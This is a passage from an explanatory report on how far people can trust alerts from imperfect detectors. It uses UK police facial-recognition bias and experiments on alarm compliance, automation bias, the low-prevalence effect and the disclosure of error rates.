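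At a threshold of 0.80, the overall rate of 2.7% is far above the rate for White volunteers and below the 5.5% for Black volunteers. That 5.5% is an average of 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women. By age, the rate was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41. The laboratory found the differences between White volunteers and the other two ethnic groups statistically significant. It is harder to say how many times higher the rates for Asian and Black volunteers are, because the margin of error on the 0.04% rate for White volunteers is as large as the rate itself.

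Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false positives, but the hit rate then differed by race. The software found 98% of Asian volunteers, 91% of White volunteers and 87% of Black volunteers. No setting in the table was equally accurate for every group.

These differences greatly affect how far a match can be trusted. Suppose that one search in ten is for someone whose photograph is in the collection, and that the threshold is 0.80. On the laboratory's figures, the right person would be in the collection in about 80% of all searches that returned a match. The figure would be 99.6% for searches with a White person's photograph and 53% for those with a Black woman's. An officer who knew only the overall figure would be too suspicious of matches for White people and far too confident in matches for Black women.

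The average also depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory calculated that, at a threshold of 0.70, 34% of searches for people not in the collection would return a false match if police searched for equal numbers of men and women from each ethnic group. With the same software and threshold, the figure fell to 13% for the mix of people whom police actually arrest, because White men make up about 69% of that mix and have the lowest false-positive rate. A force could therefore record a fairly low average while the rate for Black women remained above 70%.

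A false match can make someone in the database a suspect in a crime they had nothing to do with, but it does not harm the unknown person in the search image. The laboratory notes that the two usually belong to the same demographic group.

None of these rates is an exact measure of how often the software errs in real searches. The test photographs were generally good, whereas security footage often isn't, and the laboratory says image quality can shift the scores enough to require a different threshold. The size of the collection also affects the error rate. In the laboratory's earlier test of a live system, which scans passers-by, the false-match rate was 1 in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000 faces and 1 in 6,000 with 10,000 faces, Computer Weekly reported. The national database is over 100 times the size of the collection in the 2025 test, so a search has many more chances to turn up a stranger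 who looks similar.

Live face recognition in London shows that differences between groups need not make most alerts unreliable. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology briefing office, reports that 2,067 of 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's system in 2024–25 were true, a PPV of 99.5%. Because only ten alerts were false, the PPV could be low only for a group with very few true alerts.

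Differences between groups again depend on the threshold. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, a Cambridge research center, notes that the laboratory's 2023 test of the live system found no statistically significant variation between groups at thresholds of 0.6 or above. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports a significant imbalance at 0.58 and 0.56. Observed rates can differ even when a test finds no statistically significant variation. In the 2025 test, at a threshold of 0.85, the rates were 1.2% for Black women and zero for White volunteers, but the laboratory judged the differences too small to be statistically significant.

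Police may also change the threshold themselves. Suffolk Police, who use a different live system, told PoliticsHome that they might justify a lower threshold immediately after a terrorist attack. The cost rule can support this, because a miss would be worse than usual and a suspect may well be nearby. But officers on the street would need to know about the change, because an alert that scored just above the new threshold would be weaker evidence than any they were used to.

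### What police officers had been told

Police chiefs learned of the bias in the national database's software in September 2024, according to Wilding and Boffey. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold, and the share of searches returning possible matches fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, which summarizes a 2026 report by the police inspectorate, says instead that the council told chief constables of the change in November 2024 and lowered the threshold again later that month.

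The fall from 56% to 14% does not show whether the higher threshold was a mistake. The change may have removed mostly false matches, since raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 in the laboratory's test lowered the hit rate by only about 7 percentage points. But real search images are often poorer, so it may also have removed many correct matches with low scores. To find out, the police would have needed to follow up the lost matches and count how many were right. The council's lead for the database told DESIblitz that it had reverted to the old threshold to protect the public from people who could cause harm.

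The Home Office published the test results in December 2025, more than a year after the chiefs learned of the bias. The ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had heard of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police.

The Home Office said that, at the threshold police use, the software found the right person in over 99% of searches if that person was in the database. It said the bias occurred "in a limited set of circumstances". According to Wilding and Boffey, the Home Office refused to disclose the threshold. In the laboratory's test, the hit rate reached 99% only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower. If the Home Office took its figure from that test, police were using a threshold at which the false-positive rate was at least 2.7% overall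 and at least 9.9% for Black women. The summary gave the hit rate but neither of these false-positive rates.

The Home Office says the police reissued training and guidance to remind users of the existing safeguards. A trained operator must compare the two faces, an investigating officer must review the match, and they must look for other evidence before acting. The face comparisons may repeat the software's errors, because the software picks the most similar faces from millions, so a false match will often look convincing to a person too. Both officers also look at the same, possibly blurred, image. A phone record or an alibi would be a more independent check. The laboratory did not test how well people correct the software's bias.

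Officers did not always make such checks. *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, a statement from the police inspectorate HMICFRS, says that investigators did not always get the training they needed to understand the technology's limitations. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that inspectors also found a small number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on the technology and took inappropriate action.

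A Home Office survey suggests that the problem extended beyond a few officers. Of 779 database users, nearly two-thirds could not recall any face-recognition training in the past year, Biometric Update reports. About a third did not know that a match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification. The respondents were only 13% of eligible users, so they may not be typical. The survey also measured officers' knowledge of the rules for using a match more than their knowledge of when a match was likely to be false. Inspectors could not establish whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests.

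### Whether users can tell where a detector fails

Users can trust a system highly without understanding its limits. In *Trust Calibration as a Function of the Evolution of Uncertainty*, a survey of research on data analysis tools, Boley and Sun (2022) write that trust tends to be high both when results are nearly certain and the user knows it, and when results are uncertain and the user has not noticed. An officer who doesn't know that error rates differ between groups is in the second situation, and she may feel as confident as a colleague with a reliable match.

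Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested whether people could judge the reliability of individual results. They showed each of 418 members of the British public 15 results from software that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs. Each result came with a melanoma score, a map of the parts of the image that influenced that score, and a reliability score, which was low when the image was unlike the software's training images. The researchers deliberately included conflicting signals, such as a melanoma score of 98 out of 100 with a reliability score of 11.

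Participants received one of five introductions. Four groups saw either no examples, confident results, unconfident results or both kinds. The fifth saw both kinds and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the result for the same skin. After each case, participants rated their trust in the result and estimated its quality, with a bonus for accurate estimates.

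Only the information about distorted photographs reliably affected how closely participants' ratings of individual cases matched the software's performance. But the set of 15 cases a participant saw explained much more of the variation than the introduction did. Participants also found it hard to separate their trust in a result from their estimate of its accuracy.

Participants' calibration did not improve steadily over the 15 cases. This is weak evidence that people don't learn from experience, because only the researchers knew the correct diagnoses. Participants could see that the reliability score varied, but not whether results with low scores were wrong more often. The experiment also measured ratings by laypeople, not decisions by trained staff.

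## Experiments in which people learn an alarm's quality by using it

The people who rated melanoma results could not learn how often the software was right, because nobody told them the correct diagnoses. Many alarm experiments do give participants this kind of feedback, at least during practice, but tell them little or nothing about the detector's error rates. These experiments can show whether people learn an alarm's quality by using it, and whether they then respond sensibly.

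### Responding to a share of the alarms

Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Is Operators’ Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?* (2010), gave 56 people two jobs in a simulated chemical plant. They had 15 seconds to work out and send each order for chemicals. Meanwhile, a container of finished product arrived every eight seconds, and a red light came on if a detector judged the contents faulty. Participants could not check the container themselves, and could only click "repair" or do nothing.

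All five groups had the same detector, with a hit rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 40%. The researchers varied the base rate from 5% to 80%, which gave the groups PPVs of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Participants practiced on 100 containers, hearing a sound after every wrong decision, and then completed two 13-minute blocks without this feedback.

Participants learned the PPV fairly well. Their estimates after practice rose almost in step with the true values, although they guessed too high at 10% and too low at 70% and 90%. The groups with PPVs of 70% and 90% responded to more than 90% of alarms. The groups with lower PPVs responded to about the share of alarms they believed to be true. Psychologists call this probability matching, which Bliss, Gilson and Deaton had reported in 1995 in *Human Probability Matching Behavior in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*.

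Trust ratings followed a different pattern, as participants trusted the alarms least at a PPV of 50% and somewhat more at 10%, perhaps because an alarm that is nearly always false is at least predictable. Participants' estimates of the PPV predicted how often they responded, and their trust ratings did not explain this link. Asking staff how much they trust an alarm may therefore be a poor way to predict whether they will respond to it.

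### What matching costs

Participants gained 2 points for each right decision about a container and lost 2 for each wrong one. With these payoffs, responding to an alarm is better than ignoring it only if the PPV is above 50%. The table compares three policies over 100 alarms.

| PPV | Ignore all | Respond to a random share equal to the PPV | Respond to all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +160 | +128 | −160 |
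| 30% | +80 | +32 | −80 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | −80 | +32 | +80 |
| 90% | −160 | +128 | +160 |

At a PPV of 30%, someone who ignores every alarm is right 70 times in 100. Someone who matches, answering 30 of the 100 alarms at random, is right only 58 times, because she answers 9 true alarms and ignores 49 false ones. Matching earns less than the best policy in every row except the middle one, where all three policies earn nothing.

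The best policy is to answer every alarm or none, because participants could not tell one red light from another. If one alarm with a PPV of 30% is worth answering, so is every other. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that participants were weighing the time a response took away from the chemical orders, but that would be a reason to ignore more alarms and would hardly explain why they answered some. Participants also could not have been sampling alarms to see whether the detector had improved, since they got no feedback on individual decisions during these blocks.

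With these payoffs the mistake did little harm, but it would do much more if the danger were serious. Suppose a miss does 99 times as much harm as a needless response, and 10 of 100 alarms are true. Responding to all of them does 90 units of harm, one for each needless response, and ignoring all of them does 990. An operator who matches responds to one true alarm and nine false ones, which does 900 units of harm, almost as much as ignoring every alarm.

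Probability matching is less worrying than this calculation suggests, for two reasons. First, the published response rates are group averages, and a rate of 30% could also come from a group in which three people in ten answered every alarm and the rest answered none. Second, answering only some alarms is sensible if the operator can tell which are more likely to be real, as a nurse can when she knows which patient has a weak signal.

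Operators can also respond slowly instead of not at all. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (1995), Getty, Swets and colleagues paid participants for accuracy on a continuous tracking task and for responding quickly to warnings. Participants responded quickly when the PPV was high and mostly slowly when it was low. At middling to low PPVs, their response times fell into two clusters, so they seem either to have dropped the tracking task at once or to have put the warning off. Getty and colleagues called the experiment preliminary and judged these strategies essentially optimal for the payoffs.

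A slow response to a warning that is rarely true may therefore be reasonable. It is a mistake only if the danger is too great to justify the delay, which can't be determined from response times alone. In both experiments, people responded less to alarms that were less often true. Getty's participants adjusted by about the right amount for their payoffs. Wiczorek and Manzey's participants whose alarms had low PPVs adjusted too little, and kept answering some alarms that the scoring gave them reason to ignore.

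### False alarms and trust in silence

According to Meyer's analysis, an operator whose detector gives many false alarms but never misses a danger should comply with its alarms less but rely on its silence as much as ever. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this in 2007 and found that false alarms lowered both compliance and reliance, whereas misses lowered only reliance.

Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012), point out that the detectors in such studies made only one kind of error, so either the positive or the negative predictive value was perfect. They repeated the test with detectors that made both kinds. Sixty students looked at blurred grids of nine digits, half of which contained a 3, and had two seconds per grid to decide whether a 3 was present. On 200 of the 280 trials a red or green cue came first, and after every trial the students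 learned whether they had been right. The researchers measured compliance and reliance by how much a cue shifted a student's willingness to report a 3, relative to trials without a cue.

Two groups of students used cues with a PPV of 90% and an NPV of either 75% or 95%, and their compliance did not differ. The other two groups used cues with an NPV of 90% and a PPV of either 75% or 95%. A green cue was right equally often for both of these groups, but only the group with the higher PPV relied on it. The group with the lower PPV, which had seen more false alarms, treated a green cue as if there had been no cue.

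That meant ignoring useful information. The students saw a cue every time and learned of both kinds of error in the same way, which counts against one proposed explanation for the asymmetry, that people notice false alarms more easily than misses. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may be more afraid of missing a danger than of raising a false alarm, so any doubt about the detector makes them stop relying on it when it indicates no danger. Each group had only about 15 students, which is too few to settle the cause.

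In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications* (2016), Wiczorek and Meyer report a follow-up with 72 students, who could look at a grid again for three seconds by giving up 2 points. A right decision earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 10, so a second look was worthwhile if it raised the chance of being right by more than 10 percentage points. The researchers described the task to some students as cancer screening with an alarm system and to others as sorting two types of tissue with a decision aid. One detector was prone to false alarms, with a PPV of 60% and an NPV of 80%. Students who thought they were screening for cancer re-checked this detector's output more than any other group did, after both alarms and silences, while those who thought they were sorting tissue re-checked it least.

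The points were identical in both versions, so the scoring gave no reason to check more often for cancer. The students apparently relied on their own sense of how serious it is to miss a cancer, although the colors and labels of the cues also differed between versions. Wiczorek and Meyer also cite earlier studies in which participants who could check alarms with a low PPV checked most of them. The findings on probability matching may therefore apply less to operators who can check for themselves, such as a nurse who can walk to the bed, than to those who have only the alarm.

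People's ability to check an alarm may also explain why false alarms sometimes do less harm than misses. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots keep a cursor on a target while an alert warned them of aircraft predicted to pass within three miles. The pilots could also check the traffic on a display. In the first experiment, the simple on-off alert missed 10 conflicts in a run of 80 aircraft and gave 10 false alerts. In the second, a lower threshold cut the misses to 4 and raised the false alerts to 16. The pilots complied less with the second alert, as the cry-wolf effect predicts, but they judged conflicts more accurately and kept the cursor on the target better. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that extra false alarms can be justified.

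This is hard to reconcile with the finding that false alarms damage both compliance and reliance. However, lowering the threshold was worthwhile here. It removed more than half of the misses, while the PPV fell only from 78% to 72% because more than half of the aircraft really were on course for a conflict. If conflicts had been rare, the same change would have added many more false alerts for each miss it prevented.

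### The 70% figure

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon reviewed earlier experiments on imperfect diagnostic aids and proposed that people would do better to ignore an aid whose reliability is below a threshold, usually quoted as about 70%. Wickens and Colcombe give the threshold as about 75%, for a detector with a d-prime of 1.35, and add that people may keep depending on an aid that falls below it.

Reliability here means accuracy, the share of all cases that the detector gets right, which misleads people about rare dangers. A detector with a hit rate of 75% and a false-positive rate of 25% has a d-prime of 1.35. If half of all cases are dangerous, its accuracy, PPV and NPV are all 75%. If one case in 100 is dangerous, the same detector is still right 75% of the time, but only 3% of its alerts are true.

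An alarm with a PPV below the 70% threshold can still be useful. A hospital's asystole alarm is true a third of the time, and some rare dangers justify a response at a PPV of 2%. Treating the threshold as a cutoff would mean switching off all of these alarms. If anything carries over from the laboratory, it is probably the d-prime, which is 2.9 for the cargo scanner.

The threshold should also depend on how well the person does alone. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019), 80 students judged products by the length of bars on a screen in a quality-control task. Half the products were faulty. The researchers adjusted the bars so that an unaided student should be right about 80% of the time. Half the students had an aid that was right 90% of the time, and the others had one that was right 70% of the time.

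Students with the better aid relied on it too little. They trusted it about as much as their own judgement, although the aid was clearly better. Feedback after every decision raised their trust, reliance and performance. Students with the worse aid also used it, and feedback did not stop them. The researchers call this misuse, which may be too harsh. An ideal student who is 80% accurate alone, and whose errors are independent of the aid's, can reach about 83% by giving the worse aid its proper weight. With the better aid, she can reach about 92%, slightly above the aid's own accuracy.

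Students in the 2012 digit-searching experiment also fell short of that standard. With the best cues, which had a PPV or NPV of 95%, they reached a d-prime of 2.4 by the last block. The cues alone had a d-prime of 3.0, so the students would have scored higher by copying them. Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that people treat the work as a team effort and want a share in the decisions, even when they would do better to leave the decisions to the machine.

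### Following wrong alerts

Automation bias, or relying too much on an aid, is the opposite of under-using a good one. The students who showed it in Skitka's flying task could have checked the aid against gauges that were always right, whereas a radiologist who doubts a machine's suggestion has only the image and her own judgement.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram had a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

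| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These falls overstate the harm done by wrong suggestions because they also include the loss of the help that right ones gave. After the first ten images, the readers also had good reason to expect better suggestions than the ones that followed, since a system that is right 70% of the time has only a 3% chance of being right ten times in a row. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research showing that people's early experience of a system strongly shapes how they use it later. A hospital that tries out a detector on easy cases could mislead its staff in the same way.

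In a 2025 study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined the same 20 brain scans with and without AI, so the AI's harmful effects can be separated from its helpful ones. On some scans, the AI wrongly marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery). Inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19.

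Experience seems to have protected readers completely in the aneurysm study and only partly in the mammogram study. But the aneurysm study split nine readers into three groups, so each group's result rests on about three people. The mammogram study is better evidence on this point, and it fits the earlier reviews that found complacency in experts.

Other recent experiments have used people with no medical training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes one in which 2,784 participants reviewed suggested labels they believed came from an AI system. Participants corrected fewer wrong labels when correcting them took extra effort, and those who viewed AI more favorably also corrected fewer. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared participants from the United States Military Academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task with an AI aid. The West Point participants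 were significantly less likely to follow the aid when it was wrong on easy items.

Automation bias also occurs with large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a 2026 review, reports that physicians in a randomized study showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses when they used a state-of-the-art model, even when the model was wrong. Unlike an alert, however, a chatbot's diagnosis usually comes with reasons that a physician can read and question.

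Most of these results describe only the cases in which the aid was wrong, and by that measure even an ideal operator looks badly biased. Suppose a student who is right 80% of the time on her own perfectly combines her judgment with an aid that is right 90% of the time. She will be right in 92% of all cases, but in only about 32% of those in which the aid is wrong. Without the aid, she would have got 80% of those cases right. This large drop results from using the aid in the way that makes her most accurate overall.

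An experiment can show that people rely too much on a machine only if it compares their total errors with and without the machine, weighted by how serious each error is, or gives them a check so easy that skipping it is plainly a mistake. Reading the gauges in Skitka's experiment was such a check. The case where extra effort stopped people from correcting labels is more ordinary, because an operator with hundreds of alerts can't put unlimited effort into each.

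### Rare dangers and the human check

People who examine every case themselves can still miss rare dangers. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target and varied how often it appeared. Kunar (2022) reports in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* that searchers missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did and 30% when 1% did. Researchers call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

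The effect extends beyond students. Evans and colleagues added mammograms known to contain cancer to the normal workload of trained readers, who missed 30% of them. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) lists airport security officers and drivers among those affected, and *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* (2024) reports the effect even for highly dangerous road hazards.

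Kunar describes two reasons people miss rare targets. First, they stop searching sooner, and eye-tracking shows that they more often fail to look at the target at all. Second, they want stronger evidence before they report one. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people with targets in either 10% or 50% of images and attributed most of the misses to wandering attention.

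Requiring stronger evidence can be reasonable when targets are rare. Suppose half of the images contain a target, and a searcher misses 7% of targets and wrongly reports one in 7% of empty images. If the share with targets falls to one image in 100 and the two mistakes are equally bad, her best strategy under signal detection theory is to be so cautious that she misses about half of the targets. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false report, she should keep her original standard. The low-prevalence effect is a problem in cancer screening because readers become more cautious as cancers get rarer, while the harm of missing one stays the same. Giving up the search early is harder to defend because the searcher loses information she could have found.

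A detector changes how common the danger is among the cases an operator checks. If she checks only alerts, the prevalence she sees is the PPV. With the cargo scanner, about 15% of flagged boxes contain a bomb, compared with 1% of all boxes and 0.1% of unflagged ones. She should therefore miss a smaller share of the bombs when she checks only flagged boxes, and that share should fall as the PPV rises. But she is most likely to overlook a bomb in an unflagged box, where only she could catch the scanner's miss. She can also miss bombs in flagged boxes. If staff x-rayed those boxes instead of opening them, and missed 16% of the bombs, as Wolfe's searchers did at a prevalence of 10%, the scanner and staff together would find 76 bombs in 100 instead of 90.

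Kunar studied this combination with students whom she had trained to recognize cancers in mammograms. In each condition of her first experiment, 20 students viewed 1,000 images, 100 of which contained a cancer. A simulated detection program drew a red box around 60 of the cancers, put the box in the wrong place on 20 other images with a cancer, and drew no box on the remaining 20. It also drew a box on 225 of the 900 healthy images. About 20% of the boxes therefore marked a cancer, and 3% of the images without a box contained one. Students knew that the boxes could be wrong or missing, but not how often.

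The students found more cancers when the box was in the right place and missed many when it was in the wrong place or absent. Boxes on healthy images also led them to report cancers that weren't there. An ideal reader would accept some extra misses on images without a box, because those images were less likely to contain a cancer. The same reasoning does not justify extra misses when the box was in the wrong place. Of the 245 boxes that did not mark a cancer, 20 (8%) were on images with a cancer elsewhere, so students who found nothing inside a box had more reason to keep looking than students who saw no box.

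When students could choose to see the boxes after giving a first answer, they asked for them on only 34% of images. They missed more cancers than when the boxes appeared automatically (32% against 26%) but made fewer false reports (17% against 30%). In a second experiment, students had to give a first answer on every image and were then always shown the boxes. They missed fewer cancers than with automatic boxes, especially when a box was wrong, and did not make more false reports. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) also lists asking people to decide before they see an AI's recommendation as a way to reduce over-reliance.

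The method may make people less thorough on the first reading. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study in which people looked at less of an image on that reading if they knew that prompts would follow, perhaps because they relied on the program to catch what they missed. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, found that only a strongly worded warning reduced over-reliance.

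Nobody has found an easy cure for the low-prevalence effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) describes seven earlier attempts, including slowing searchers down and having them work in pairs. The only one that helped was mixing in bursts of images in which targets were common and searchers got feedback. It also increased false alarms, so it may have worked mainly by making people more willing to report a target.

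### Drivers who ignored the warnings

One recent study found neither matching nor over-reliance. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, Song and Wolfe (2026) showed licensed drivers dashcam clips of up to five seconds. In the first experiment, every clip contained a hazard, and 46 drivers had to locate it as fast as they could. Three beeps made them faster, even when the beeps came a tenth of a second after the hazard began. Some hazards came without beeps, but there were no false warnings.

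The second experiment, with 48 drivers, added false warnings. Half of the clips had a hazard, and half of the clips in the warning block had beeps. Of the 100 warnings, 80 were true for one group and 50 for the other. When a hazard was present, the beeps made no measurable difference to speed or accuracy in either group.

Ignoring the beeps was the right response for the 50% group, because beeps were as common in safe clips as in dangerous ones and so carried no information. In the 80% group, a warning was four times as likely with a hazard as without one, so drivers who ignored it lost useful information. They may have had little to gain from it, though, since drivers located hazards correctly 93% of the time on average, in short clips that they were watching closely. A distracted driver on a long journey might benefit more.

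The result also conflicts with simulator studies in which drivers kept responding to imperfect warnings. Song and Wolfe note that some of those studies had eight or fewer false alarms in a session, while theirs had at least 20. They suggest that people may tolerate a certain number of false alarms in a session, regardless of the share of warnings that are false. If so, experiments that pack many false alarms into an hour will exaggerate how soon people stop responding at work, where the same number might take months to accumulate.

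Experiments have to make dangers more common than they are in real life, because rare ones take too long to study. If one container in 10,000 had been faulty in the simulated chemical plant, a participant would have waited 22 hours on average for the first one. In most of the alarm experiments, half or nearly half of the cases were dangerous. Even Kunar's 10% is far above the prevalence in breast-cancer screening, which *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) puts at 0.3% to 0.4%. Frequent events keep participants expecting something to happen, so Song and Wolfe regard the response times they measured as an optimistic estimate of how quickly drivers would respond on the road.

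Most participants were also students or other novices, playing for points or a small bonus. Those acting as chemical-plant operators could earn at most €15. Using novices is a bigger problem for the results on compliance than for the low-prevalence effect. Trained readers show the low-prevalence effect in their own clinics, but a nurse or controller has years of other evidence about which alarms to believe. No participant risked killing a patient or having to answer to a superior by ignoring an alarm. Telling students that the task was cancer screening changed their behavior even though their pay stayed the same, which suggests that real stakes would change it too, probably toward more checking.

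Participants may also distrust a warning because they know psychologists designed it. Drivers who choose to use a warning system, by contrast, presumably expect it to work. Song and Wolfe cite studies of police-reported collisions that found forward-collision warnings reduced crash rates, even though only a small proportion of these warnings come before a real near-collision.

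## Experiments in which people are told the error rates

Most participants in the experiments so far had to find out for themselves how good the detector was. A more direct test of the claim that nobody can judge an alert without the detector's error rates is to compare people who are told the rates with people who are not. The results of two such experiments seem to contradict each other.

### Sonar mines and simulated mammograms

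In the first experiment, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (*The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, 2021) asked 70 people from a Canadian university to play a naval commander looking for mines in sonar images of the seabed. Half the images contained a mine, and a detector drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine. Each participant saw 100 images with the detector on a strict setting and 100 with it on a loose setting, and got no feedback. The detector was right about 83% of the images on both settings.

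| Setting | Mines flagged | Mine-free images flagged | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 39 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 87% | 80% |
| Loose | 45 of 50 | 12 of 50 | 79% | 88% |

Before each block, half the participants learned whether the false-alarm rate was 12% or 24%. The others knew only that the detector was imperfect and that its false-alarm rate could change.

Informed participants trusted the detector more. They were also about equally ready to report a mine on both of the detector's settings, whereas uninformed participants reported mines more readily on the setting at which the detector did. Knocton and colleagues consider the informed participants' consistency better because mines were equally common throughout. Signal detection theory mostly supports this view. If a miss and a false report are equally bad, an ideal operator's readiness to report a mine would shift in the same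 direction as the detector's, but only about a tenth as far.

The information raised participants' trust in the detector but did not help them find mines. The two groups had about the same d-prime. Participants classified about 81% to 82% of the images correctly with the detector and about 84% in their second block without it. Someone with 84% accuracy, whose errors were independent of the detector's, could have reached about 90% by combining their own judgment well with the detector's output.

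The second, larger experiment had a less encouraging result. For *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, Kunar, Montana and Watson (2024) recruited 645 people online and trained them to recognize a cancer in a mammogram. Each person then judged 200 mammograms, 12 of which (6%) contained a cancer. Six groups of about 100 people saw red boxes from a simulated detection program, which marked 33%, 67% or 83% of the cancers. For each percentage, one group was told the figure and another was not. A seventh, smaller group saw no boxes.

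Informed readers reported more cancers that weren't there than uninformed readers did, and missed just as many real ones. They had a lower d-prime, and a smaller share of the cancers they reported were real. The extra false reports came from the groups with the 33% and 67% programs, and the evidence was much stronger at 67%. At 83%, disclosure made no difference to false reports.

### A hit rate is not a PPV

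One research team told sonar operators the false-positive rate, which matters most for judging an alert. Mammogram readers in the other study learned the hit rate, which matters more for judging the absence of an alert. Neither team told participants the positive predictive value (PPV).

The hit rate and the PPV differed greatly in the mammogram task. All three programs also drew boxes on 47 of the 188 healthy images, and sometimes put a box in the wrong place on an image with a cancer.

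| Hit rate disclosed | Images with a box | Boxes that marked a cancer | Share of boxes that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 55 | 4 | 7% |
| 67% | 57 | 8 | 14% |
| 83% | 58 | 10 | 17% |

Readers in the last group learned that the box "will highlight the cancer 83% of the time", which is easy to misread as an 83% chance that any given box marks a cancer. This misreading could explain why informed readers made more false reports, but that is an inference, because Kunar and colleagues did not ask readers what they thought the figure meant. Their results also count against the simplest version of this explanation, in which readers mistook the hit rate for the PPV. That mistake would have put readers in the 83% group furthest from the truth, yet that group made no extra false reports.

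Kunar and colleagues suggest that readers may have trusted the program too much after learning its accuracy, or that those who learned its accuracy was low may have stopped using it. Comparisons with the group that had no program favor the second explanation. Uninformed readers with the 33% program made fewer false reports than that group, while informed readers with the 33% and 67% programs made about as many as that group.

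The hit rate may also have changed how readers treated images without a box. Because cancers were rare, even the program with a 33% hit rate was right about 141 of the 145 images it left unmarked, an NPV of 97%. But a reader told that the program finds only a third of cancers might understandably conclude that the absence of a box means little, and so report a doubtful shadow. That reader would be confusing the hit rate with the NPV. Comparing false reports on images with and without boxes could help to separate these explanations.

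Confusing an error rate with a predictive value would have done little harm in the sonar task. On the strict setting, the detector flagged 12% of mine-free images, and 13% of its alerts were false. On the loose setting the figures were 24% and 21%. They are close because half the images contained a mine. (The script that participants received said that false alarms would occur on 12% or 24% "of the trials", which taken literally is twice the true number.)

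The two experiments therefore conflict less than they seem to. Disclosure increased trust in one and false reports in the other, but neither experiment found that it improved detection. They also did not test the full claim, because no group was told both error rates.

### Which figures help operators most

Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, compared three ways of describing the same detector. Sixty students at the University of Michigan steered a simulated swarm of drones while a detector searched the drones' photographs for a person who posed a threat. Each trial lasted ten seconds, and 30% contained a threat. Students could look at the photographs themselves, but only by leaving the steering display.

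One group learned the detector's overall accuracy, another its PPV and NPV, and the third its hit rate and correct-rejection rate, which is the share of harmless cases it leaves unflagged (100% minus the false-positive rate). To make sure participants understood their measure, the researchers had them calculate it from an example until they got it right. The figures stayed on the screen throughout. Everyone used a weaker detector in one block and a better one in the other.

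| | Overall accuracy | PPV and NPV | Hit and correct-rejection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures disclosed, weaker detector | 74% | 54% and 92% | 87% and 69% |
| Figures disclosed, better detector | 90% | 78% and 97% | 93% and 89% |
| Silences left unchecked, weaker detector | 47% | 84% | 38% |
| Silences left unchecked, better detector | 80% | 91% | 60% |
| Points per trial, weaker detector | 10.58 | 10.97 | 9.93 |
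| Points per trial, better detector | 12.15 | 12.22 | 11.38 |

Students told the predictive values relied most on the detector's silence. Those told the hit and correct-rejection rates checked more often, steered worse and earned the fewest points. The three groups did not differ significantly in how much they trusted the detector, how often they reported a threat without checking, or how accurately they detected threats. More useful figures helped students mainly by leaving them more time to steer.

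Du and colleagues judge the students' reliance against the NPV. They argue that if 92% of silences are right, an ideal operator should leave about 92% of silences unchecked. This is probability matching, and the scoring does not justify it. With the weaker detector, a threat was present in 2 of 26 silences. Students lost at most 5 points for missing a threat, so checking a silence gained them less than 0.4 points on average. If they lost more than that in steering with each check, they should have relied on every silence.

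They also say that students checked alerts far more often than they should have. But 11 of the weaker detector's 24 alerts were false, and students scored nothing for reporting a false alert and 5 points for correctly rejecting one. Checking an alert was therefore worth up to 2.3 points on average, before counting the delay and the lost steering. Total scores are a better guide than either of these comparisons, and they were higher with the predictive values than with the error rates.

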